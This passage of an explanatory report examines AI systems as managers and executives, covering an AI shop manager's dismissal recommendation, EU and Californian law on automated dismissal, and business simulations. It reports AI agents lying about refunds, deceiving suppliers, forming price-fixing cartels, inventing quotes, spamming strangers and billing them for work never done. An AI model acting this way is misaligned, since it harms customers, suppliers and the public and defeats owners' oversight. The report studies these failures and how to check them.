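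The fairest description is that Andon Labs asked its AI for a recommendation and dismissed an employee on the basis of it. Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) correctly describes the AI's role as recommending the firing. The full title of an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), presents the firing as "Leading to Financial Losses". That causal claim is backwards, because Petersson blames the losses partly on Luna having been too soft, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

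Nearly every fact about the case comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. That is a good reason to distrust the word "fired", but less reason to distrust the company's admission that Luna "needed a nudge", because the admission weakens the company's own headline.

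### Waiting to be asked

Once Luna had the handbook and the full history in view, it judged the case about as a human manager would. Petersson complained that a human would have reached that judgment much sooner. Andon Labs considers this delay typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are bad at retaining knowledge for months and acting on their own initiative.

Luna advertised jobs and bought stock without anyone telling it when to, so The Next Web goes too far in writing that every decision of consequence so far has followed a human prompt. A more likely explanation is that most of a shop manager's work arrives as something to answer, such as a supplier's email or a job application. "No worries" is a reasonable answer to any single late arrival, but someone has to keep count, unprompted, to notice that the seventeenth is different from the first.

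Ordinary timesheet software could have counted the late arrivals and notified Luna of the third. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift, even if all six punctual shifts came first. If those three fell within 30 days, the written warning was due at that point. A warning then would also have been fairer to the employee, who was late for weeks without consequence and then lost the job over it.

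This weakness is tolerable in an AI adviser, because people bring it questions, but much more serious in an officer, who has to act without being asked. A company can set up software to trigger some of these actions, as with the timesheet, but only for problems it has already thought of.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has similar trouble. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, screened the résumés, held the phone interviews and made the offers on its own. It was worse at purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf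 they called the "Hall of Shame".

Staff are good at catching that kind of mistake because they have to work with the eggs, but they have less reason to object when the manager is too generous to them. Luna and Mona together approved all 26 leave requests they received. Most leave requests are reasonable, so this doesn't prove a fault, but a manager who has never refused one may not be checking the rota first. Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law, and Andon Labs, as the employer, would be liable for any breach.

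### Seven models and the same employee

Andon Labs reran the dismissal decision on seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. The more capable models recommended it more consistently, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. After a user of the social network X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model known for flattering its users, would spare the employee, the lab tested it too. GPT-4o chose dismissal in only 20 percent of runs.

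Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of recommending it in all three runs, so the four unanimous models may differ more than they seem to. A replay also starts from a case that people have already picked out, so it tests the judgement that Luna eventually showed but not the ability to notice a problem, which is where Luna failed.

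Even so, the differences between models should worry anyone who works for one. The handbook was the same in every run, yet the chance of losing the job ranged from zero in three runs, or one in five with GPT-4o, to near certainty. A company that upgrades the model behind its AI manager has in effect changed managers, perhaps overnight and without telling the staff. It would be sensible to run old disciplinary cases through the new model first and check whether the decisions change.

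Petersson rejected the idea that the dismissal showed an AI to be more ruthless than a human boss, but he is concerned that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". If he is right, the leniency that cost Andon Labs money in 2026 will not protect workers for long.

The same models were far less strict about hiring. After the dismissal, Luna looked for a replacement and found an applicant with several warning signs, including many short jobs. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person and treated the job changes as broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them of what had gone wrong with the dismissed employee, they decided to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

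Luna could not reach any of the referees. It still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one referee to confirm the applicant's record for the hire to go ahead. None did, and the applicant did not get the job.

Having a different model check the AI's decision, as is often advised, would not have helped here, because seven models from more than one company made the same recommendation about the applicant every time. The rule about references worked, much as the compulsory price checks had worked for Claudius.

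The models probably handled the dismissal differently because they had a written rule and a long record of someone breaking it. In the hiring, they had no rule and were relying on an applicant's own account of a career, so the decision called for some suspicion. This was only one applicant, though, and the models might be more careful with another.

### Working for Luna

The employees disagree about Luna. One who had worked there since the opening told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". A colleague's dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to make money. Ynetnews reports that workers called answering to an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting". These workers all have guaranteed pay, which most employees of an AI-run shop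 would not have.

Luna ran the shop unreliably from day to day. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something. Customers order by talking to Luna on a wired telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take any payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs they bought arrived broken.

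That visit matters for answerability as well as customer service. Andon Labs could switch Luna off at any time, but the shop would then be left as it was on that June day, with a person behind the counter who had goods to sell and no right to sell them. An owner who wants to be able to withdraw an AI manager's authority has to decide beforehand who will receive it and give that person a working till.

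The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to LobsterBlog. At that rate, about $7,800 a month, the money would run out around April 2027, roughly two years before the lease ends. The rate may be a poor measure of management, since some of the money presumably went on fitting out and stocking a new shop. In September, Slashdot summed up a reporter's visit with the words "No Customers". Petersson attributes the losses to Luna's leniency and its lack of business intuition. The second seems far more important, since even if each of the 17 late arrivals had cost the shop $100, the total would be only $1,700.

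Andon Labs had only one dismissal to review and a professional interest in studying it. Suppose a chain had 500 shops, each with its own Luna, and its head office received 40 recommendations a week to dismiss a worker. The person reviewing them would have at most an hour for each, would know none of the workers, and would see a tidy list of offences in every file. The reviewer would approve most of the recommendations, and such a review may not count as a human decision under the law on automated dismissal.

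## Dismissal by algorithm: the Uber ruling and the demand for a human decision

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that three of the closures were automated decisions, even though Uber said that two employees had to agree before it closed any account. EU law mostly forbids automated decisions when someone's income is at stake.

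### The drivers and the risk team

Three of the drivers worked in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber told each of them that it had found fraud and that its decision was final. Only the message to the third driver explained what the driver had supposedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

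Uber's software checked for fraud using dozens of rules. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) gives the example of a driver who repeatedly cancels rides within a short time. The driver may be committing "cancellation fraud" or may have a faulty car, and Uber's human reviewers were supposed to tell the difference.

These reviewers belonged to a risk team in Kraków. According to Uber's account, as summarised by the law firm De Clercq, the team investigated each fraud signal under internal protocols, and Uber closed an account only if two team members agreed. On paper, this was a stronger check than one manager's signature. In 2021, a lower court accepted this process as "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

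### What Article 22 forbids

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In 2023, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, read this as a general ban that applies even if the worker never invokes it.

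The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Losing a contract and an income clearly counts as significant, so the case depended mostly on the meaning of "solely". If any human involvement were enough, a company could escape Article 22 by having someone press a button to approve each decision. EU regulators' guidelines rule this out by requiring the involvement of someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

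Pikamäe went further in the same opinion, which concerned Schufa, a German credit agency. He argued that when a lender relies heavily on a credit score, the score is the decision, even if the lender formally grants or refuses the loan. The Court of Justice agreed in December 2023. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges looked at who had real authority and gave little weight to formal authority. The Schufa case involved two separate companies, so it did not settle whether the same reasoning applies inside one. If it does, an AI manager that only "recommends" dismissals could still be making automated decisions.

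### Why two reviewers were not enough

Uber's own documents weakened its case. Uber said in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions when it deactivated users for fraud, and its messages to three of the drivers described no concrete conduct. The trade news site TaxiPoint reports that Uber also did not make clear how qualified its reviewers were, and that they decided remotely without hearing the drivers. The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

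The distance alone seems a weak reason, because a reviewer in Kraków who phones the driver can learn more than one in London who never calls.

The third driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, the driver did not dispute this, and the court found that enough to make real human intervention plausible. The court seems to have given the interview more weight than the two signatures.

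The court found that Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome, not that they had never opened the files. A company whose reviewers work carefully but keep no record of what they looked at could lose for the same reason.

The court also ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had gone into the decisions and roughly how much each had counted. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything. Six months later, a court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU.

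### What a reviewer needs

Together, the judgment and the regulators' guidance imply that a human reviewer needs the evidence, the competence and time to assess it, and the power to reach a different decision. The judgment itself does not list these requirements.

The human reviewer needs evidence beyond the software's own file. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft of its guidance, describes an algorithm that marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A human reviewer might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. Unlike Uber's software, an AI agent built on a language model can also write a persuasive case for dismissal, so the reviewer needs to see the timesheets and messages themselves and hear the worker's side.

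Competence means knowing how to judge the case and, at least roughly, how the software arrived at its result. If no single person has both kinds of knowledge, the authority suggests using a team.

On time, the authority says that there is no ideal amount, only that less time makes the review less meaningful.

A reviewer must be able to overrule the software in practice. In another of the authority's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been shown how to change anything in the system. Reviewers may also stop objecting if the company punishes them for wrongly overruling the software.

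Andon Labs' staff, who knew the employee's record and had the final say over Luna's recommendation, would probably have passed this test.

### The law at the end of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for a simpler breach. The case began with complaints from French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data regulator CNIL, no human took part when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

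Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber also told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, says there is no final court decision yet.

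The temporary blocks matter most for AI managers. A company might let an agent suspend a worker immediately and leave the dismissal to a human the following week. If the fine survives the appeal, the suspension may also need a human decision, because the worker loses income from the first day.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets a stricter rule for companies like Uber. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, even if the worker consents to an automated one. The platform must give written reasons for the decision. The people who oversee its systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not punish these people for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive covers only platform work, so it would not protect the staff of an ordinary shop with an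 AI manager.

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It classes AI systems meant for hiring, promotion or dismissal decisions as high-risk. An employer that uses one must tell the workers and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. The Act demands less than the directive, since a person can oversee a system without taking each decision. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

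In California, where Luna works, the legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2025, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. The state's civil rights regulator has confirmed, in separate rules that took effect the same month, that discrimination law applies when an employer uses automated tools.

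California's privacy regulator has come closer to the European test. Larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including dismissals, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with its rules. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions match the test's requirements for competence, evidence and power, but the rules don't mention time. A business covered by the rules may still automate a dismissal, but it generally has to notify workers, explain the decision on request and offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Most Californian workers also have fewer grounds to contest a dismissal than European ones, because their employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason.

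### Slower, and perhaps no fairer

Employers object that compulsory review is slow and may not make decisions any fairer. If a platform waits a day for a reviewer, a suspected fraudster keeps driving that day. The Dutch authority concedes that human reviewers have biases, and that removing these can be a reason to use an algorithm. It also warns that some people accept whatever the software produces, while others distrust it even when it is known to be more accurate than they are.

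Suppose an AI recommends 100 dismissals, of which 90 are justified and 10 are mistakes. A reviewer catches five of the mistakes but also wrongly rejects nine of the justified dismissals. The review reduces the number of correct decisions from 90 to 86, so an employer who counts only correct outcomes would do better without the reviewer.

But wrongly dismissing a worker is worse than wrongly keeping one. The employer can later reconsider the nine workers it wrongly kept, and will probably have more evidence against them by then. The five workers whom the reviewer saved would have lost their income for no good reason.

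Contestability, the worker's ability to challenge a decision and get an answer, matters apart from accuracy. Even if the AI were right 99 times in 100, the worker it got wrong would still need a way to challenge the decision. Metikoš points out that nobody can contest a decision without understanding its grounds, so the worker needs to know the reasons. The worker also needs someone who has to consider the reply and can reverse the decision. Contestability often improves accuracy as well, because the worker may know relevant facts that nobody else does.

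However, contestability alone does not require a human decision before the dismissal. An employer could let the AI dismiss people immediately and offer them a prompt human appeal. The case for prior review is that the worker would have no income in the meantime and might give up rather than appeal. That case would be much weaker if the employer kept paying the worker until the appeal was over.

An AI could also review the appeal, perhaps more patiently than a tired manager would, but nobody could hold the AI responsible for the result.

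### Sixty dismissals in an hour

A hypothetical manager at a large retail chain approves 60 of an AI's dismissal recommendations in an hour. She is experienced and understands the system fairly well, so she has the competence to review its recommendations, and she has at least the formal power to reject any of them.

She does not have enough time, because an adult reads about 250 words a minute. She can read the AI's summary but not the timesheets behind it, and she can't phone the worker. This means she also lacks the evidence, even if she can open every record. The lack of time probably weakens her power as well. If an approval takes one click and a rejection takes a written explanation, each rejection puts her further behind.

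Her approval of all 60 recommendations is suspicious too. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the chance that 60 recommendations contain no mistake is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 percent, so she has almost certainly approved at least one dismissal she should have stopped.

The chain's decisions would most likely count as automated under Article 22. Uber lost even though it had two reviewers for each case, written protocols and a rule that both reviewers must agree. The chain has one reviewer, who has a minute per case. If the workers were couriers, the Platform Work Directive would be no easier to satisfy, because its requirement that a human take the decision would mean little if a one-minute review were enough.

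A minute could still be enough for the last step of a longer process. If the manager had heard each worker and read the records the week before, signing 60 decisions in an hour would be unremarkable. The company would need to show that she had held those hearings and read the records.

Reviewing each dismissal properly would take less time than the objection about slowness suggests. If a manager spent half an hour reading the records and half an hour hearing from the worker, the 60 cases would take 60 hours, or about a week and a half. At $60 an hour, each review would cost $60, which is small compared with the cost of hiring a replacement.

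The company should also check whether the manager is really deciding. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests having reviewers form their own view before they see the algorithm's, and mixing in cases that the algorithm did not select. The chain could slip the files of ten punctual, well-regarded workers in among the manager's cases, each with an invented recommendation to dismiss. If the manager approves those too, the company learns that its review is symbolic before a court finds the same.

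## Strategy: simulated chief executives and a plan to put an AI in charge of a real company

Decisions such as whether to enter a new market are the core of a chief executive's job. They are harder to review than a dismissal, which a manager can check against timesheets, because no such record exists and the company may wait years to learn whether the decision was right. Companies have announced AI chief executives since 2022, but the early ones had little authority beyond the title.

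### Tang Yu and Mika

In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese games and education company, named an AI system called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of one of its subsidiaries. The company was still using the title in 2024, when it announced that Tang Yu had won "China's Best Virtual Employee of the Year" (NetDragon, 2024). Tang Yu ranked below a human, Liu Luyuan, who has been chief executive of the parent company since 2007. NetDragon also lists Liu as its compliance officer and one of its authorised representatives.

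Dictador, a Polish company best known for its rum, appointed a humanoid robot called Mika as CEO in August 2022. The president of its European business called the decision "revolutionary and bold". According to *Meet Mika* (Dixit, 2023), however, the robot was only an "experimental CEO", and human executives still made the major decisions. Fortune (2023) reports that people kept control of hiring and firing, while Mika mostly chose artists to design custom bottles. Choosing artists gave Mika some real authority, but no more than a company could give a marketing assistant.

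### The simulated car company

The first well-known test of an AI's strategic judgement was a business game that ran from February to July 2024. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes the experiment, which appeared in Harvard Business Review. The 344 participants, made up of students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, each ran a simulated car company built on real data about the American car market. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game.

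Each round represented a financial year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Players had to raise the company's market value and keep their jobs for as long as possible under a simulated board that set performance targets.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers. It beat them on almost every measure, including profitability and market share, and was especially good at designing appealing cars while keeping costs down. But the board dismissed it sooner than any of the students. The game included shocks such as the slump in demand during the Covid pandemic. After some early success, GPT-4o had risked everything on short-term growth, while the best students had grown more slowly and could adapt. Entrepreneur quoted Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, as saying that the model was "not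 very good at handling abrupt changes".

A hypothetical example shows how a player can lead on nearly every measure and still lose the job. Suppose a company with an aggressive plan earns $120 million in a normal year and loses $300 million in a slump, while one with a cautious plan earns $100 million and loses $50 million. After four normal years, the aggressive company is $80 million ahead, but one slump then puts it $170 million behind.

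The researchers concluded that AI lacks the human intuition and foresight needed in a crisis. Their results don't fit this conclusion well, because the bank managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o and also lost their jobs sooner than the students. The game seems to have separated cautious players from aggressive ones more than people from machines. The comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage, because the best two players in a large group of students probably had some luck as well as skill, and luck matters a lot in a slump.

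GPT-4o is now more than two years old, so its dismissal says little about current models.

### A year at the vending machine

Andon Labs has tested much newer models on a smaller business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version of the test, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. The agent looks for wholesalers online, orders by email, sets prices and sends a second AI to restock the machine. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the season, the weather and the day of the week.

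Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In one run it acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, failed to restock the machine and declared the business closed. It then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee kept leaving its account.

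Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up. This weakens the explanation that Claudius gave away the Wall Street Journal's stock because its context window was full.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The benchmark ranks models by their average bank balance at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 in February 2026, up from $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. The best models keep working at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers.

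These scores are still low. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The record has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, the models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though few trends in AI have stayed linear for that long. A real person might well make less than the estimate, which assumes a good strategy.

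An AI agent running a vending machine has little room for strategy because it cannot switch to another kind of business. Researchers have built larger simulations this year. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests that put an AI in charge of a supermarket, a cross-border online shop or up to four online stores with a shared warehouse. These businesses are harder to manage, but the AI still does not choose what kind of business to run.

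### What a profit mandate leaves out

Andon Labs' instructions tell the agent to maximise its profits and say that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" after one year. In February 2026 the lab reported how Opus 4.6 had earned its record. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not, and deceived suppliers about its past purchases. The refund that Inc. describes was for $3.50.

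Opus 4.6 was also tested in a version where several agents run machines at the same location. It organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism adds that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock.

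Each of these tricks could raise the balance, and the mandate gave the model no reason to avoid them. Shareholders want profit from a human chief executive too, but they don't have to spell out every limit. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and a human executive could go to prison for it. A cheated supplier may also tell others. In the simulation, the business ends after a year and nobody goes to court, so the only consequences are those that affect the balance.

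A board that appoints an AI would have to write down much of what it can leave unsaid with a person. For example, the board might require the AI to pay every refund it promises and ban it from discussing prices with competitors. The company's payment system could also send each refund automatically as soon as the AI promises it.

The conduct of later Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and earned less. Two weeks later, the lab tested Claude Fable 5 and found the old tactics again. The model invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In the lab's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's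 *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 were both in the top ten by final balance in late September, while the better-behaved Opus 4.8 was not. A company that picked its AI manager by that measure would not have chosen the most honest of the three. A model might be more careful with real customers than in these simulations, but a company would be unwise to rely on that.

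### The priorities a model brings with it

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94 percent believed that AI could give better advice than at least one of their board members. To meet that standard, an AI would only have to give better advice than the weakest director.

Park used 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, to measure how firmly training fixes the supplier's priorities in such advice. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the contamination, or halt production and find the source.

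Park put each dilemma to the models neutrally, then with added pressure from shareholders, competitors or looming bankruptcy, and ran each version 50 times. For cases where most neutral runs chose the option that fits the supplier's values, such as halting production, Park measured how often pressure changed the majority answer. The Llama model changed its majority answer in 67 percent of these cases before the values training and in 9 percent after it. The figure was 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT and under 2 percent for Claude (1 of 60 cases).

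The more one-sided a model's starting preference, the harder it is to overturn. If p is the share of neutral runs in which the model picks its favoured option, the smallest shift that brings it to an even split is

½ × ln(0.5 / p) + ½ × ln(0.5 / (1 − p))

This is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. A company would therefore have to move a model that is 99 percent decided about three times as far as one that is 90 percent decided, and the supplier's training may not allow the model to move that far.

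Training also changed whose interests came first. Park asked the two Llama versions to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. Shareholders came first in 69 percent of the rankings before training and 28 percent afterwards, while customers rose from 8 percent to 42 percent. Many people would prefer the trained model's priorities, but a board would want to know about the change before taking the model's advice on dividends.

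Some of this rigidity is reasonable. A looming bankruptcy makes stopping the production line more expensive, but it does not make the food safer. Park counts how often a model changes its recommendation but does not judge whether it should have, so a low figure could mean that the model was too rigid or that it was right not to change.

Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever gave in to pressure in Park's study, while Opus 4.6 lied to a customer over $3.50. Haiku is a small model, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks were also very different. Haiku chose between two options where the ethical problem was obvious, while Opus 4.6 made thousands of small choices to increase its balance. A board that interviews a model about its values will learn little about how it behaves in the middle of a long job.

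### Businesses that the AI chose

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, gives the AI more strategic freedom. Models come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business got a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

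All 15 businesses lost money. Claude's five, which included Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 each. Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

This ranking rewards inaction, because an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have won. Seventy-seven hours is also a very short time to judge a new company, and most human founders would probably have lost money too. Still, Claude's 11 sales are arguably a better sign of business sense than GPT's smaller loss.

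The rules probably affected how the agents behaved. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven models each got $300, a computer, 72 hours and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". They earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Another model, Muse, put itself to sleep for over 40 hours in a row.

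Bottleneck Labs also paid about $2,800 for the models' computing, far more than the $360 the agents spent on their businesses. Although an AI chief executive draws no salary, a company should count the AI's computing as an expense.

### Good forecasts and good strategy

AI systems do much better at predicting events. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Chief executives constantly need forecasts, and a system that can reliably tell a 30 percent chance from a 40 percent chance would be valuable to any board, because such small differences can decide a strategy. Suppose a product launch costs $2 million and brings in $6 million if a rival stays out of the market, and nothing otherwise. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of staying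 out, the launch brings in $1.8 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 40 percent, it brings in $2.4 million on average and is worth doing.

But in a forecasting contest, somebody else writes the questions, and events later show which answers were right. A chief executive has to come up with the launch, estimate the $6 million, and consider that the launch may provoke the rival. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks is growing. The contrast between the rising scores on Vending-Bench and the 15 real businesses that lost money fits their argument, although three days of trading is weak evidence.

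A board can still use the forecasting skill by requiring an AI to attach dated predictions to each strategy it proposes, such as a 60 percent chance of 200 customers by June. Over a few dozen proposals, the board would learn whether things the AI calls 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time. It would learn this long before it knew whether the strategies had worked, but it would not know whether the AI had overlooked better ones.

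### Skyfall's plan to buy a company

In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it would buy a small business for up to $1 million and install an AI chief executive, with the goal of doubling revenue in six months. According to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*, it was looking for a "micro-B2B-SaaS" business, a very small firm that sells software subscriptions to other companies. Skyfall's investors include Inovia Capital, Garage Capital and Fidelity, but Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business* that the company won't disclose how much it has raised.

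PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* describes a plan in which the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while humans would sign the acquisition documents, set up the banking and file the taxes. This would give the AI far more authority than Tang Yu or Mika is known to have held. The plan would also avoid the question of the AI's legal power, because a person would provide the signatures the law requires. Skyfall, as the owner, would be responsible for what the AI did.

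Bottleneck Labs has already tried something similar on a tiny scale. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an OpenAI model ran GutCheck, a simple iPhone app, for 24 hours with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, while the agent's balance fell from $350 to $250.50. The 8 percent gain in users is hard to interpret without knowing how many the app usually gained in a day.

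Skyfall's experiment needs the same kind of baseline. To double its revenue in six months, a company has to grow by about 12 percent a month. A business already growing by 5 percent a month would grow by 34 percent in that time without the AI. Skyfall should publish the business's monthly revenue from well before the purchase. Ideally, it would also buy a second, similar business and give a human manager the same budget and target.

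Revenue is also easy to increase in ways that damage a company. Suppose 500 customers each pay $50 a month. If the AI doubles the price and 30 percent of them leave, monthly revenue rises from $25,000 to $35,000, but the company has lost 150 customers and annoyed the rest. An AI could also spend more on advertising than the new customers will ever pay. A mandate to double revenue leaves out even more than the profit goal in Vending-Bench, which at least required the agent to cover its costs.

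| What might explain the growth | What Skyfall would have to publish |
|---|---|
| The business was already growing | Monthly revenue from before the purchase, and results from a comparable business |
| Heavy spending on advertising | Profit after advertising and computing costs |
| A price rise that customers have not yet reacted to | Cancellations and complaints, including those after the six months |
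| Help from Skyfall's staff | Every human intervention, with the AI's original proposal |

Human interventions matter most for judging how much authority the AI really had. Gizmodo reports that Skyfall plans to reduce human involvement gradually, so people might do much of the work in the early months. A useful record would include every decision that a person blocked, changed or delayed. It would also include every time someone prompted the AI to act, since Luna dismissed nobody until Andon Labs' staff raised the matter. A person's refusal to sign a contract the AI has negotiated would also count as an override, even if Skyfall regards the signature as a legal formality.

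For each override, Skyfall should record what the AI had decided and estimate what that decision would have cost the company, because a count of overrides doesn't show how much each one mattered. If people changed 20 of the AI's 1,000 decisions, Skyfall could truthfully say that the AI had made 98 percent of them alone, even if one of the 20 was a plan to cancel every customer's contract and the human who stopped it saved the company.

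Skyfall has promised to document the experiment in public, including any failures. Even a complete account would cover only one company for six months, and too few strategic decisions to form much of a track record. A failure might be more informative than a success, because the record could show which decision went wrong and whether anyone at Skyfall had expected it to.

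## A board vote for an AI in Kazakhstan, and who may legally hold company office

Skyfall's plan has people sign for the company, so nobody has to decide whether its AI may lawfully hold an office. The government of Kazakhstan went further in September 2025, when it elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that manages the country's national companies. SKAI got one vote, the same as the prime minister, who chairs the board. Kazakh company law, however, allows only human beings to hold board seats.

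### SKAI's first year

SKAI (short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), it analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The software runs in a closed system on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Marabai reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. All the human directors are men, while SKAI, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), appears on a screen at meetings as a smiling young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns.

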